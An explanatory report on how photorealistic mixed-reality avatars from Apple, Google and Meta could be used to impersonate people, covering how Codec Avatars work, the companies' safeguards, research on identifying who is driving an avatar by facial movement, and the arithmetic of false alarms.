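# Deepfake impersonation through realistic avatars in mixed reality, and who is most at risk

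## What a mixed-reality avatar is and how it can be used to impersonate someone

Mixed reality covers experiences that people enter through a headset or display glasses. The device shows the wearer digital people and objects, either in a wholly virtual scene (virtual reality) or over a view of the real room (augmented reality). Terms vary, and *Biometrics in Extended Reality* (Agarwal, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2024) uses "extended reality" for all of these experiences and "mixed reality" for only one branch. An avatar is the figure that represents a person there. When the person turns their head, lifts a hand or speaks, the avatar does the same in front of everyone else present.

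Most avatars look nothing like their owners. In social VR, where headset users meet and talk in online virtual spaces such as VRChat, a person may appear as a cartoon, an animal or a robot. Stylised human avatars look a little more like their owners. For example, users of Google's Meet video-call service can appear as a Samsung Galaxy Avatar, which starts from a preset and lets them change the hair, face shape, clothing and make-up. A photorealistic avatar has the closest likeness, as a moving digital double of a particular real person. A system builds it from an initial scan or recording of that person, a step called enrolment.

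People don't treat a cartoon avatar as proof of who is speaking, but when an avatar looks like someone they know, they may accept the face as proof of identity, as they do in person. Agarwal and colleagues expect this realism to increase trust between users, so they want such avatars protected against identity theft and impersonation.

The worry comes from deepfakes, which are images, videos or voices that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Many deepfakes are recordings, so the forger can make several attempts in private and release the best one. The audience can replay the recording but can't question the person in it. In a live deepfake, software lays another person's face over the forger's own, frame by frame, during a call. The forger can't redo mistakes but can answer questions, as a fraudster needs to. *Deepfake in the Metaverse* (Tariq,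 Abuadbba and Moore, 2023) points to an early example on ordinary screens, a fake Elon Musk who joined Zoom meetings.

A photorealistic avatar is always generated live, even in honest use. Broadly, the system stores whose face appears in an identity code and what the face is doing at each moment in a separate expression code. If someone else supplies the expressions while the identity code stays the same, the avatar shows the owner's face making that person's expressions.

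An employee in a virtual office might see her colleague Daniel walk up and ask for the draft of a contract. Daniel is the target, the person whose face and body the avatar shows. The driver is the person or program that controls the avatar's movements. Normally, Daniel is both. Avatar spoofing occurs if somebody else drives the avatar without his permission and the employee hands over the contract because she thinks the driver is Daniel. Tariq and colleagues describe a similar scenario, also hypothetical, in which a faked boss or co-worker gives instructions.

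### What people can actually buy

As of December 2026, two companies have photorealistic avatars in the hands of headset owners and a third has announced a release.

| Avatar | Device | Status | Enrolment | What moves the face | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Persona | Vision Pro | Available since February 2024 | The headset's own cameras | Headset sensors | A flat picture, or a 3D figure for other Vision Pro users |
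| Google Likeness | Samsung Galaxy XR | Beta since December 2025 | Phone app | Face and hand tracking | A flat picture |
| Meta Hologram | Ray-Ban Display glasses | US early access planned for fall 2026 | Phone app | The wearer's voice | Flat video, shoulders up |
| Meta Hologram | Meta VR Glasses | Planned for spring 2027 | Phone camera | Headset tracking and voice | A 3D figure, full-body if Meta's plan holds |

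Road to VR's *Google is Rolling out Photorealistic ‘Likeness’ Avatars on Android XR*, published when Google's beta came out, still calls Apple's Personas the state of the art among consumer avatars and notes that Google could not yet send a Likeness in 3D. Google's *Create & Manage your Likeness* says that making a Likeness requires a Pixel 8, Galaxy S23, Z Fold5 or newer phone, and warns that Google deletes a new avatar if its owner does not log in on the headset within a day.

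Hardware has limited how many people use tracked avatars, which need cameras that track the eyes and mouth. Many of the lighter glasses planned for Google's Android XR system lack these cameras, according to UC Today's *Google Unveils Photorealistic ‘Likeness’ Avatars for Android XR*. Meta's display glasses lack them too. According to Heaney (2026), in *Hologram*, a report for the news site UploadVR, a generative model on Meta's servers instead estimates the wearer's facial movements from microphone audio and produces a video of their face saying the words, without filming it during the call. The other person on the call needs only WhatsApp on a phone.

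Because a voice now animates the avatar's face, the risk of impersonation will depend largely on whether Meta checks that the voice and face belong to the same person. It is unclear whether the early access has begun.

It is hard to say how many people own a suitable headset. Apple reportedly sold up to 200,000 Vision Pros during the two-week pre-order period in early 2024. That figure is nearly three years old, covers one product, and counts headsets rather than people who made a Persona. The Vision Pro now starts at $3,699, which does not suggest a mass market. A fair guess is that Apple and Samsung together have hundreds of thousands of headset owners, not tens of millions. Meta's much cheaper Quest 3 is due to get Holograms at a later date, which could increase the number of people with a suitable headset more than anything now on sale.

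People who do not own a headset are also at risk. Likeness users can join calls with people on ordinary webcams, so the person a fraudster deceives may never have worn a headset. The person being impersonated does not need one either if the fraudster can build the avatar from photographs.

### Why a deepfake detector does not help much

An ordinary deepfake detector estimates whether a computer made a face. This is useful on a normal video call, where honest callers appear through a camera and a computer-made face is a bad sign. In a headset, every caller's face is computer-made, so the estimate can't distinguish an impostor from an honest caller. Tariq and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had built their detectors for the physical world and had not considered virtual worlds. Suitable training data alone would not solve this problem.

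One of Heaney's clips shows a Meta employee switching from his phone's selfie camera to his Hologram during a call. Suppose a flawless detector had been watching. It would have passed the first part of the call and flagged the second, although the same man was talking throughout. Now suppose a thief had been driving the Hologram. The detector would have raised exactly the same flag. In the language of probability, the alarm is as likely with the owner as with an impostor:

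P(alarm | owner drives) = P(alarm | impostor drives)

If a detector flags honest and fraudulent avatars equally often, an alarm doesn't change the odds of fraud. The detector can still be useful at a company that bans avatars from its calls, because any synthetic face there breaks the rule. Where honest people use avatars, the realism of the face doesn't show who is controlling it. Evidence of that has to come from the account and device that sent the avatar, the way it moves, or what the person controlling it knows.

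An avatar can also convince viewers despite visible flaws. For the first few seconds of a demonstration call, Heaney assumed he was seeing video from the phone camera of a Meta employee he had met minutes earlier. He could pick out small errors in his own Hologram. Pero (2026) describes the same experience in *Meta's Unnerving Holograms Might Just Break Your Brain*, written for Gizmodo. A Meta representative's Hologram convinced him on a call, while his own had a smile that was not quite right and eyes a little too wide. He found the full-body version on the VR glasses perhaps a little more compelling. He knew it was a projection, and it had a low resolution and lighting that did not match the room, yet it felt almost as if someone were there with him.

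Both accounts come from journalists in short demonstrations that Meta ran, so they prove little about the public. They suggest that a new colleague or a client is easier to fool than a spouse. But even a spouse who notices the odd smile can't tell from it who is controlling the avatar, because the smile would look just as odd if the real owner were.

### Four routes to avatar spoofing

An impostor can use the owner's unlocked device or account, copy the stored identity code, build a new avatar from pictures, or tamper with what the deceived person's headset shows. *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality* (Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2025) provides a threat model, an account of who might attack a system and from where, that helps locate most of these attacks. It traces the avatar data from the owner's headset, which reads and encodes the eyes and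 face, to the apps on that headset that use the result, the servers that store it or pass it on, and the other people's headsets that receive it. The model also assumes that the attacker knows how the avatar generator works.

The least technical attack is to use the owner's own device, and it comes at the start of that path. Somebody picks up an unlocked headset or gets into the account, and the system presents them as the owner. Wilson and colleagues exclude compromised headsets from their model because someone who controls the headset has the raw eye and face recordings and can rebuild the avatar whatever protection is applied later. They leave this problem to hardware security and to checks on who is wearing the device. The Vision Pro, for instance, can scan the wearer's iris. Tariq and colleagues similarly point out that virtual offices have no physical check on who comes in.

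Wilson and colleagues are most concerned about someone copying the identity code, which they find could happen in three places. An app that looks harmless could keep the code it received for drawing the avatar and use it later. Someone could break into a server or data centre, or its operator could be untrustworthy. Another participant's headset could also leak the code, perhaps without its owner knowing, if malicious software on it collects incoming data. Such a theft is serious because users can't replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen password.

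A product's exposure depends on what it sends. A Hologram call from the Ray-Ban glasses sends finished video, so according to Heaney's description, the receiving phone doesn't need an identity code and should have none to steal. The risk is instead concentrated on Meta's servers, where the model runs. A leak through another user's headset becomes a serious risk when a system sends the code itself and each receiving device renders the avatar.

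An attacker can avoid the network altogether by building a new avatar from photographs or a phone scan. Wilson and colleagues observe that some research systems now need only a single photograph, so the attacker need not steal any code, and they call impersonation attempts "inevitable" wherever photorealistic avatars spread. The first claim is well supported, but the second overlooks that the attacker must also get the forged avatar into a place where people will trust it. Meta's enrolment requires users to turn their head in several directions, smile, and answer open-ended questions at length while the phone records. Still photographs can't do this, though a good live deepfake held up to the phone perhaps could. A platform that accepts avatars made elsewhere would not have this obstacle.

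Impersonation is even easier on ordinary video calls. A fraudster can send a deepfake from a laptop and explain any stiffness by claiming to be calling from mixed-reality glasses. That excuse will sound reasonable once people are used to their real colleagues' avatars looking slightly odd. This is a prediction, but the fraud would need no new technology.

An impostor could also tamper with the deceived person's headset. Malicious software on her device could paint Daniel's face over whoever is really standing there, or change that person's displayed name. Daniel's account, headset and identity code would all be untouched, and the server's records would show nothing odd, since the impostor logged in as himself. Wilson and colleagues consider a compromised headset at the receiving end, but only one that steals the code, not one that changes what the wearer sees. The attack is limited because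 the intruder must first take over that particular headset, and only its wearer sees the false Daniel.

All four remain predictions for headsets in this literature. Wilson and colleagues report no actual theft of a photorealistic avatar. They base their argument on how easy avatars have become to make and on the harm deepfakes have already done elsewhere, in scams, sexual images and political smears. They also predict that minors may face a higher risk. Tariq and colleagues describe hypothetical scenarios, and the one real incident they include, the fake Musk, took place on Zoom.

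## How Meta and Apple turn a face scan into an avatar

Meta's researchers have published the design of their photorealistic avatars, called Codec Avatars, including the equations, so readers can see exactly where an impostor could step in. A codec is a pair of programs. The encoder reduces a signal, in this case a person's face, to a small set of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the face from those numbers. Meta first showed Codec Avatars in 2019, as Pero recalls, but the full version is still not on sale. Even the Hologram planned for Meta's VR Glasses will not be a true three-dimensional Codec Avatar at launch, according to Heaney.

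*Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the research system in detail and shows it running in live two-way calls on an off-the-shelf headset.

### From a scan to a moving face

The process begins with a scan of the owner's face at rest, which software turns into two flat images. The neutral texture, T_neu, holds the colours of the skin, spread out in the way a world map spreads out a globe. The neutral geometry, G_neu, uses the same layout but stores the position of each point of the face in three dimensions. The identity encoder, E_id, is a neural network that takes both images and produces the identity code, Θ_id (theta):

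Θ_id = E_id(T_neu, G_neu)

The identity code is a large set of maps, at several resolutions, containing adjustments to the decoder's inner workings. The decoder is a general model of human faces, and Daniel's adjustments turn it into a model of his face. The system computes them from his resting face, so it needs to do this only once.

To teach the system about expressions, Meta's researchers filmed people in a dome of cameras. For each moment of a performance, the software subtracts the person's neutral texture and geometry, which leaves only the change, such as a raised corner of the mouth. The expression encoder, E_exp, turns these differences (marked Δ) into the expression code, e:

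e = E_exp(ΔT_exp, ΔG_exp)

The expression code is a 4-by-4 grid with 16 numbers in each cell, for a total of 256. Each number mainly affects one region of the face. The researchers chose this layout partly so that the same values would have roughly the same effect on every face, such as lowering the jaw.

A user at home has no dome. The headset in the experiments had four inward-facing cameras, one on each eye and two that caught the mouth at a steep angle. A further encoder, E_univ, learned to estimate the same 256 numbers from those views:

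(ê, ĝ) = E_univ(x; y_1, …, y_6)

Here x stands for the four current camera images, and ê and ĝ are estimates of the expression code and the direction of the eyes. The images y_1 to y_6 come from a short calibration in which the user makes six set expressions, such as a fully dropped jaw. These give the encoder a measure of how far the user's face moves. This kind of calibration cut the error in the shape of the face by 18%.

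The system compresses four images of 192 by 192 pixels, nearly 150,000 values in all, into 256 numbers for the expression and six for the gaze.

The decoder, D, then builds the face:

M, G = D(e, v, g; Θ_id)

The viewpoint, v, is six numbers that fix where the viewer is looking from. The gaze, g, is three numbers for the direction of each eye. The semicolon sets off the identity code, which stays the same while everything else changes from frame to frame. D returns G, the shape of the face at that moment, and M, a set of coloured, partly transparent blocks arranged on that shape. One more step produces the picture:

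I_vol = R_vol(G, M, v; K)

The renderer, R_vol, follows each line of sight through the blocks and adds up the colour along it. K contains the virtual camera's settings, such as focal length, and I_vol is the finished image.

During a call, the encoder runs at the sender's end and the decoder at the receiver's, so the face crosses the network as codes instead of video. At 32 bits per number, one expression code takes up one kilobyte. The receiver's end also needs the owner's identity code, which led Wilson and colleagues to worry about leaks from other people's headsets.

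### Why one person can drive another's face

Suppose someone called Mark wants to pass for Daniel. The decoder's inputs in an honest call and a spoofed one would be:

Daniel drives: D(e_Daniel, v, g_Daniel; Θ_Daniel)

Mark drives: D(e_Mark, v, g_Mark; Θ_Daniel)

Daniel's identity code and Mark's expression code are both ordinary inputs to the decoder. Mark's expression code has the same 256 entries as Daniel's, with the same meanings, and the decoder receives no information about whose face produced it. It therefore renders Daniel's face with Mark's smirk. Viewers never see Mark's beard or skin, because the pictures from his headset go no further than the encoder. Mark can impersonate Daniel without looking like him if he has a headset and either Daniel's identity code or a device that holds it.

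Any check that e and Θ_id belong to the same person therefore has to sit outside the decoder.

Meta's researchers deliberately made expression codes interchangeable. Earlier Codec Avatars had a separate encoder for each person, which required a long recording session and its own training. A slight shift of the headset or a change of lighting could make it inaccurate. Such a sensitive encoder would probably have tracked a stranger's face badly, giving the avatar's owner some accidental protection. The universal encoder works for any new user, including an impostor, after six expressions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that making the encoder work so easily for new users raises the risk of abuse. Their pictures show one wearer's expressions on several other people's avatars.

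That demonstrated the mechanism in a laboratory, and nobody was deceived. It is still stronger evidence than a hypothetical scenario because driving someone else's avatar is a normal function of the system.

The separation between face and movement isn't perfect, though. A person has several slightly different resting expressions, and Bai and colleagues consider it an open question whether a transferred one should look more like the driver's or the target's. Some of Mark's habits may therefore show on Daniel's face, so it might be possible to recognise a driver by movement.

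### How well it tracks a stranger

Bai and colleagues had detailed face models and headset recordings of 266 people. They trained the encoder on 234 of them and kept 32 for testing. They had also trained it on over 600 million frames from more than 17,000 other headset wearers, for whom they had no face models. For this training, the researchers added extra cameras to the headset and hid 90% of each image those cameras took. The software then had to reconstruct the hidden part with the help of an expression code, which the encoder produced from the ordinary cameras' images. To do this well, the encoder had to capture the wearer's facial expression.

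On the 32 unseen people, the average mouth-shape error was 2.083 millimetres. This is the sum of the errors in the mouth's width, from corner to corner, and its opening, from lip to lip, measured against reference values. Meta's existing face-tracking software, adapted to the same task, had an error of 3.229 millimetres. Without training on the 17,000, the new encoder had an error of 2.355 millimetres. The paper's text once gives 2.083 as the lower-face error, but its results table lists that error as 1.394. Gaze was off by 4.9 degrees on average.

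A two-millimetre error on a mouth is small, but it can matter in speech. The researchers found that the lips were sometimes slightly wrong when people talked. Tongue tracking was poor, and a hand in front of the cameras could cause strange distortions.

The test measured how faithfully each person's own avatar reproduced their movements, not how convincing Mark would be as Daniel. The scores come from comparisons with a computed reference rather than from viewers. The test is relevant to spoofing only because it showed that the encoder did not need earlier data from the wearer. An impostor would need only the brief calibration, not a long training session.

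Most of the avatars came from the dome, and a criminal is unlikely to get a victim into it. However, Bai and colleagues also show the encoder driving four avatars that were new to both the encoder and the decoder, three of them made from phone scans. They include pictures but no error figures, and they leave the full use of phone scans to later work. So a wearer can drive an avatar made with a phone, but we don't know how accurately from this experiment.

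### The researchers' warnings and remedies

Bai and colleagues identify impersonation as the risk most relevant to their work, because it could make people lose trust in the whole medium. They warn most plainly that someone with physical access to the owner's device could put it on and control the owner's avatar. They propose a PIN set at enrolment or a biometric check before each use. They also suggest recording the six calibration expressions at enrolment and reusing them in every later session. The system would then apply the owner's calibration to an impostor's face, which might make the avatar move less well, but this is a guess that the paper doesn't test.

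A PIN offers little protection against a partner or colleague who has watched the owner type it, and none if the owner is part of the deception. Bai and colleagues give the example of an owner who lets someone else use the avatar for a supervised exam or a job interview. A login alone can't prevent this, because the owner can share the PIN or pass a fingerprint check and then step aside.

They suggest comparing the person inside the headset with the avatar on display. This is possible with a photorealistic avatar, which is supposed to look like its wearer, but not with a cartoon. Part of the method already exists. To produce training data, the researchers' software adjusts a person's avatar until it matches the images from the headset cameras. If Mark were wearing the headset, Daniel's avatar should match those images poorly however the software adjusted it. Bai and colleagues say only that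 the technique might extend to live verification.

Such a check would be the best of their proposals because it deals with both theft and collusion, but it has to run on camera images that the system can trust. If Mark uses modified software to send expression codes straight into the call, he bypasses the check. The receiver would therefore need proof that a genuine headset had run it.

For impersonation that other safeguards miss, Bai and colleagues recommend telling owners when someone uses their avatar and letting users report suspected cases, as banks and social networks do with suspicious activity. Such a notice would help Daniel only if it reached him before his colleague sent the contract.

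### What Meta has published since 2024

Later work at Meta keeps the interchangeable expression codes. *LUCAS* (2025) separates the hair from the face and gives each its own identity encoder and decoder. It keeps one expression code for everybody so that expressions transfer consistently between people. *Generative Head-Mounted Camera Captures for Photorealistic Avatars* (2025) uses the same grid of 4 × 4 × 16 numbers and also describes the headset encoder's output as independent of identity. Meta has also released the dome and headset recordings of 256 of the people in Bai and colleagues' study, which outsiders can use to build similar systems.

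The full design has stayed in the laboratory partly because headsets lack the processing power to run it. *ESCA* (2025) measured the full Codec Avatar model on the chip that powers the Quest 3. Each frame took 39.6 milliseconds, or about 25 frames a second, not counting the time for the cameras, the network and the final rendering. The goal was 90 frames a second, which allows about 11 milliseconds for everything. UploadVR pointed out in 2025 that the Quest 3 and 3S also lack eye- and face-tracking cameras. Until then, the better-looking Codec Avatars had run on PC graphics cards.

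These limits delay honest users more than fraudsters. Someone who wants to impersonate one valuable target can afford a powerful PC.

### What protects a Persona or a Likeness

Apple and Google already offer customers avatars, so their safeguards matter more today than Meta's proposals. The main sources are Apple's *Persona & Privacy* (2025) and Google's instructions for Likeness. Both are the companies' own descriptions, not independent security tests.

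| | Apple Persona | Google Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The headset's cameras record the face, head, upper body and expressions | A phone app records the face, using the same Google Account as the headset |
| Storage | On the headset, perhaps with an encrypted copy on Apple's servers | On the headset, after a temporary copy in Google's cloud |
| Copies on other people's devices | Encrypted, for up to 30 days after a FaceTime call | None mentioned |
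| What unlocks it | An iris scan, for owners who enable Optic ID | Access to the account and device, plus an app lock if the owner sets one |
| What apps get | A video feed, if the owner allows it | The avatar in place of the selfie camera |

The biggest difference is what happens when somebody else picks up the headset. Apple's iris scan, Optic ID, uses infrared cameras to check whether the wearer is the enrolled user. Apple says in *About Optic ID advanced technology* that enabling Optic ID links the Persona to that enrolment, and the Persona then works only after a successful scan. The iris data never leaves the headset, according to Apple's *Optic ID & Privacy*, so a break-in at Apple's servers should not expose it.

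This comes close to the match between wearer and avatar that Bai and colleagues wanted. The iris scan confirms that the wearer is the person who enrolled, but it can't by itself rule out that the Persona shows someone else's face, which would matter if two people colluded at enrolment.

Google warns that anyone with access to the owner's account and device can use a Likeness. It advises owners to set up the app's lock screen before they start, but doesn't require it. In a shared household or office, an owner who skips that step faces roughly the risk that Bai and colleagues described. If the headset is stolen, the owner can sign it out of the account remotely, which makes every Likeness on that account inaccessible. Deleting a Likeness removes it from all synced devices.

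Google also offers an avatar attached to a Google Account, which is separate from the Likeness. According to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar*, the owner can see when and where the recording was made and which services have used the avatar. A similar list for headset avatars would give owners a chance to spot use by somebody else, though only after it had happened.

Apple's protection has already had a flaw that might have let an unauthenticated user use an unprotected Persona. Apple lists it in *About the security content of visionOS 1.1*, the notes for an early update to the Vision Pro's software, where it attributes the flaw to a permissions fault and credits Patrick Reardon with reporting it. *CVE-2024-23295* (2024), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, dates the flaw's publication to 8 March 2024, the month after the headset went on sale,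 and rates its severity as medium, at 5.5 out of 10.

The threat from a borrowed headset is more than a prediction, because a product on sale had this flaw. There is no sign that anybody used it to impersonate an owner. In the same notes, Apple says attackers may have exploited a different flaw, but it gives no such warning about the Persona flaw.

During FaceTime calls on the Vision Pro, Apple sends the user's Persona to everyone on the call, and an encrypted copy may stay on their headsets for up to 30 days. Apple says they can view it only while they are on a call with its owner. If that protection holds, a former colleague can't open last week's copy and animate it. But the Persona's security then depends partly on every headset that has recently received it, including those whose owners don't install updates.

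An app with permission receives only a video feed of the moving Persona, which is enough to record the owner but not to make the avatar perform something new. A Likeness also appears in calls as a flat image, so it works in Google Meet, Zoom and Messenger without special integration, as UC Today notes. The app doesn't receive the underlying avatar, but Zoom, for example, may have no technical reason to treat the image differently from a webcam's, and the other people on the call may see no label identifying it as an avatar.

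### From a camera dome to one photograph

All these safeguards protect only an avatar that the owner made, not one that somebody else builds. The amount of material needed to build someone else's avatar has fallen quickly to a single photograph, and the person in it may never learn that anyone used it.

In *FiCA*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how methods for making avatars have changed. Methods that start from a phone video can take hours just to track the face, and some must then adjust the model to that person. PanoHead, from 2023, builds a head from one portrait in about 80 seconds, but the head can't move. GAGAvatar, which Xuangeng Chu and Tatsuya Harada presented in 2024, builds one that can move, but it has trouble with extreme expressions. It represents the head as a cloud of 3D Gaussians, soft coloured blobs that blend into a solid-looking surface. FiCA, developed at Meta,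 turns a single portrait into a movable Codec Avatar in about five seconds.

FiCA replaces the neutral scan in Bai and colleagues' first equation with an informed guess. Software first works out which part of the head each pixel of the photograph shows, which gives an incomplete texture and shape. A diffusion model, the kind of AI that many image generators use, then produces a complete version, including areas the photograph doesn't show, such as the inside of the mouth. Another network compares the result with the photograph and corrects details like the skin tone. The finished texture, T, and geometry, G, go into an identity encoder as before:

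Ψ_id = E_id(T, G)

Ψ_id (psi) does the same job as Θ_id. The decoder combines it with an expression code, a viewpoint and a gaze, and draws the photographed person doing whatever the driver does. Kim and colleagues note that the expression codes can come from ordinary face tracking, headset cameras or a generative model. If a generative model supplies them, the driver need not be a person.

The researchers compared FiCA with five other single-photograph methods on 16 people who were not in FiCA's training data. They used face-recognition software to score how closely each moving avatar resembled the original portrait, with 1 being a perfect match. FiCA scored 0.59, the next-best method, VOODOO 3D, scored 0.43, and GAGAvatar scored 0.35. On one measure of visual similarity, however, GAGAvatar did very slightly better than FiCA.

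FiCA had an advantage in this comparison because the 16 subjects came from the same studio as part of its training data. Each avatar was also driven by its own subject's expressions, so the scores don't cover avatars controlled by an impostor. And resemblance measured by software is only a proxy for whether a fraud would convince a colleague or a daughter. Kim and colleagues report that harsh lighting and motion blur in the photograph can spoil the result. Even so, the gap between 2024 and 2026 is large, and many people post clear, well-lit portraits on their professional profiles.

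A full-body avatar takes somewhat more. In *Large-scale Codec Avatars*, Li, Khirodkar and colleagues (2026) build one from a handful of pictures in seconds, with control down to individual fingers. Their model learned to handle all sorts of hair and clothing from a million ordinary videos of people. Studio recordings of 2,737 participants, each filmed by 200 cameras, then improved the avatars' expressions and three-dimensional shape. The driver moves the avatar with 128 numbers for the face, 138 for the body pose and six for the gaze. Codec Avatars long depended on expensive recordings of the person depicted, but this system needs only a few pictures of the target because other people sat for the studio recordings in advance.

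Neither Meta paper describes putting an avatar made from photographs into Apple's or Google's product. An impostor would still need a convincing voice and a way around the enrolment steps. On a video call that accepts any camera feed, the avatar could appear as a flat picture, as a genuine Likeness does.

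## An experiment on telling an avatar's owner from an impostor

An impostor with a perfect copy of somebody's face and voice still has to move the avatar, and people move their faces differently. One person raises the left eyebrow more than the right, and another smiles while talking. If enough of these habits show on the avatar's face, software might recognise who is controlling it, but Bai and colleagues left open whether enough of them do. This would be a form of behavioural biometrics, the recognition of people by how they move or speak instead of how they look.

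*Is It Really You?* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, tested whether software could tell an avatar's owner from an impostor by facial movement alone. It assumed that the impostor had a flawless copy of the avatar.

### How the Madrid test worked

The footage came from two public collections of actors speaking to a camera. In CREMA-D, 91 actors say 12 set sentences in six emotional tones, such as anger or fear. In RAVDESS, 24 actors say two sentences in eight tones. The researchers chose one picture of each actor and animated it with GAGAvatar, which builds a movable head from a single photograph.

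Suppose Daniel and Mark are two of the actors. Combining Daniel's picture with his own recordings gives a genuine clip, which represents Daniel using his own avatar, while combining it with Mark's recordings gives an impostor clip. Both clips show Daniel's face, and Mark's voice can't identify him because GAGAvatar doesn't use sound.

Face-tracking software then located 468 points on the avatar's face in every frame, and the researchers kept 109 around the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and jaw. They measured each position from the tip of the nose and divided it by the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, so the head's position and size in the picture made no difference. Each clip had 50 frames and lasted a little under two seconds.

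Lines between neighbouring points turned each frame into a mesh of triangles. A graph network, a neural network designed for linked points, processed the mesh in three layers. In each layer, every point takes in information from the points linked to it, so the network can register movements that go together, such as two eyebrows rising at once. It produces a summary of 256 numbers for each frame, h_t. An attention step then gives each frame a weight, α_t, and adds the frames up into one summary, z, for the whole clip:

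z = α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + … + α_50 h_50

The weights tended to peak near the height of a distinctive expression, such as a wide-open mouth, and to stay low while the face was still. Order doesn't affect a sum, so this design probably captures which expressions a person makes better than how one expression leads into the next.

The network learned from triplets of clips. The anchor, a, could be any clip. The positive, p, had the same driver as the anchor and the negative, n, had a different one, whatever faces they showed. In its usual form, the penalty for this kind of training is:

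L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two clips' summaries and m is a safety margin. The penalty reaches zero only when the clip with the same driver is at least m closer to the anchor than the other clip is. The network cannot identify the driver from the avatar's face, so it has to use the movement.

For the final test, the researchers used actors who had not appeared in training. They compared one genuine reference clip of Daniel's avatar with other genuine clips of it and with clips in which other people controlled its face.

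### What it found

The researchers reported their results as AUC, the chance that a test scores a random genuine case above a random impostor case. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect test gives 100%.

| Training data | AUC on CREMA-D actors | AUC on RAVDESS actors |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 82.58% | 75.38% |
| RAVDESS | 78.78% | 69.92% |
| Both | 83.31% | 74.66% |

So facial movement distinguishes an impostor from the avatar's owner to some extent, even when the face is identical. RAVDESS was the harder test regardless of the training data, and a network trained on CREMA-D did better on it than one trained on RAVDESS itself. The researchers point to CREMA-D's larger cast and more varied expressions as an explanation. But RAVDESS has only 24 actors, and only some of them were in the test, so a difference of about a point could easily be chance.

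They also ran the system on the original recordings, without avatars, to estimate how well it could do if avatars copied movement perfectly. The best result was about 83%, hardly better than with avatars, which suggests that the system limited the scores more than GAGAvatar did.

### Other ways to recognise the driver

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had already named this task avatar fingerprinting. For the 2024 paper *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues recorded 46 people talking in pairs on video calls, partly in their own words. They added recordings of the CREMA-D and RAVDESS actors, bringing the total to 161 people, and used them all to make more than 650,000 synthetic videos. Their system measures the distances between all pairs of 126 facial points over 71 frames. They also shuffled the frames of some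 clips and trained the system to treat the scrambled version as a different driver, so that it would take the order of movements into account. This raised the AUC from 85.0% to 86.8%.

The Madrid laboratory later tested more recent generators. In *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting*, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues (2026) averaged the graph network's scores with those of two systems built on general-purpose image models. On CREMA-D clips made with GAGAvatar, the combination reached 93.8% and the graph network alone reached 88.0%, both above the supposed ceiling of 83%. Part of the graph network's improvement may come from changes in the evaluation, because this time the researchers averaged comparisons across whole videos and used different test actors.

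Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, dispense with facial points. Their network describes each frame in numbers and subtracts each description from the next. If a description is roughly the sum of the avatar's fixed appearance, s, and the driver's movement, μ_t, the appearance cancels out:

(s + μ_{t+1}) − (s + μ_t) = μ_{t+1} − μ_t

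A version that saw only one still frame scored 61%, so most of the useful information lies in movement.

A different method applies to video-call systems that work much like a Codec Avatar call, sending a portrait once and then only a code for the caller's pose and expression. A fraudster can send somebody else's portrait at the start and "puppeteer" it for the rest of the call. The code should describe only pose and expression, but it also carries traces of the sender's own anatomy, such as the distance between the eyes or the curve of the jaw. The software described in *Unmasking Puppeteers* (Samadi Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) amplifies these traces and checks them against the portrait, without needing earlier recordings of the caller.

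*Unveil the Mask* (Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and hardest test, which used clips of people both speaking and listening. Listeners reveal less about their identity because they mostly nod, shift their gaze and make slight expressions. The two clips in a comparison could also show different avatars, and half the test material came from generators absent from the training data.

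| System | AUC in familiar conditions | AUC in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prashnani and colleagues, 2024 | 84–87% | 82–85% with other generators |
| Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025 | 70–83% | 75–79% with the other dataset |
| Samadi Vahdati and colleagues, 2025 | 97% on average | 92.5% with other datasets |
| Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, combined scores | 79–95% | As low as 67.5% |
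| Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026 | 87.7% | 83–87% with other generators |
| Ogata and colleagues, 2026 | Not separate | 76.9% over familiar and new generators |

The right-hand column matters most, since a defender can't choose the impostor's software. The Madrid combination scored 95.2% on CREMA-D clips generated by LivePortrait, but only 67.5% on RAVDESS actors with the same generator. It had evidently learned some features of the recordings rather than of the people in them. Ogata and colleagues' result is low partly because their task was harder than the one facing a system guarding Daniel's account, which could always compare Daniel's face with itself. But people in meetings spend much of their time listening.

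The puppeteering result is the strongest. Seven ordinary deepfake detectors scored only between 50% and 68% on the same calls. The method might also work on Codec Avatars, but Samadi Vahdati and colleagues didn't test them, and Meta's interchangeable expression codes may contain less information about a person's anatomy. The receiver also needs access to the code, which a Likeness on Zoom or a Hologram on WhatsApp doesn't provide.

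### What an alarm would mean on a real call

A hypothetical detector catches 75% of impostors and wrongly flags 25% of owners. A system with an AUC of about 83% would perform like this at one setting if owners' and impostors' scores followed bell curves of equal width. The example also assumes that one call in 1,000 has an impostor, which is an invented figure.

Real alarms: 1 × 0.75 = 0.75

False alarms: 999 × 0.25 = 249.75

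Share of alarms that are real: 0.75 / 250.5 ≈ 0.3%

For every 1,000 calls, the detector raises about 250 alarms, and on average fewer than one of them is for an impostor. Unlike an ordinary deepfake detector's alarm, this one is three times as likely with an impostor as with the owner. But impostors are so rare that even after an alarm, the caller is very unlikely to be one, and staff who saw so many false alarms would soon ignore them all.

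A larger share of the same detector's alarms are real where fraud is more common. If a company ran it only on calls in which someone requested a payment to a new account, and one in 20 of those calls was fraudulent, about 14% of alarms would be real. That could justify phoning the person back on a known number.

Another option is to wait for more evidence before raising the alarm. The table returns to one impostor in 1,000 calls.

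| Rule for an alarm | Impostors caught | Owners flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious clip | 0.75 | 250 | 0.3% |
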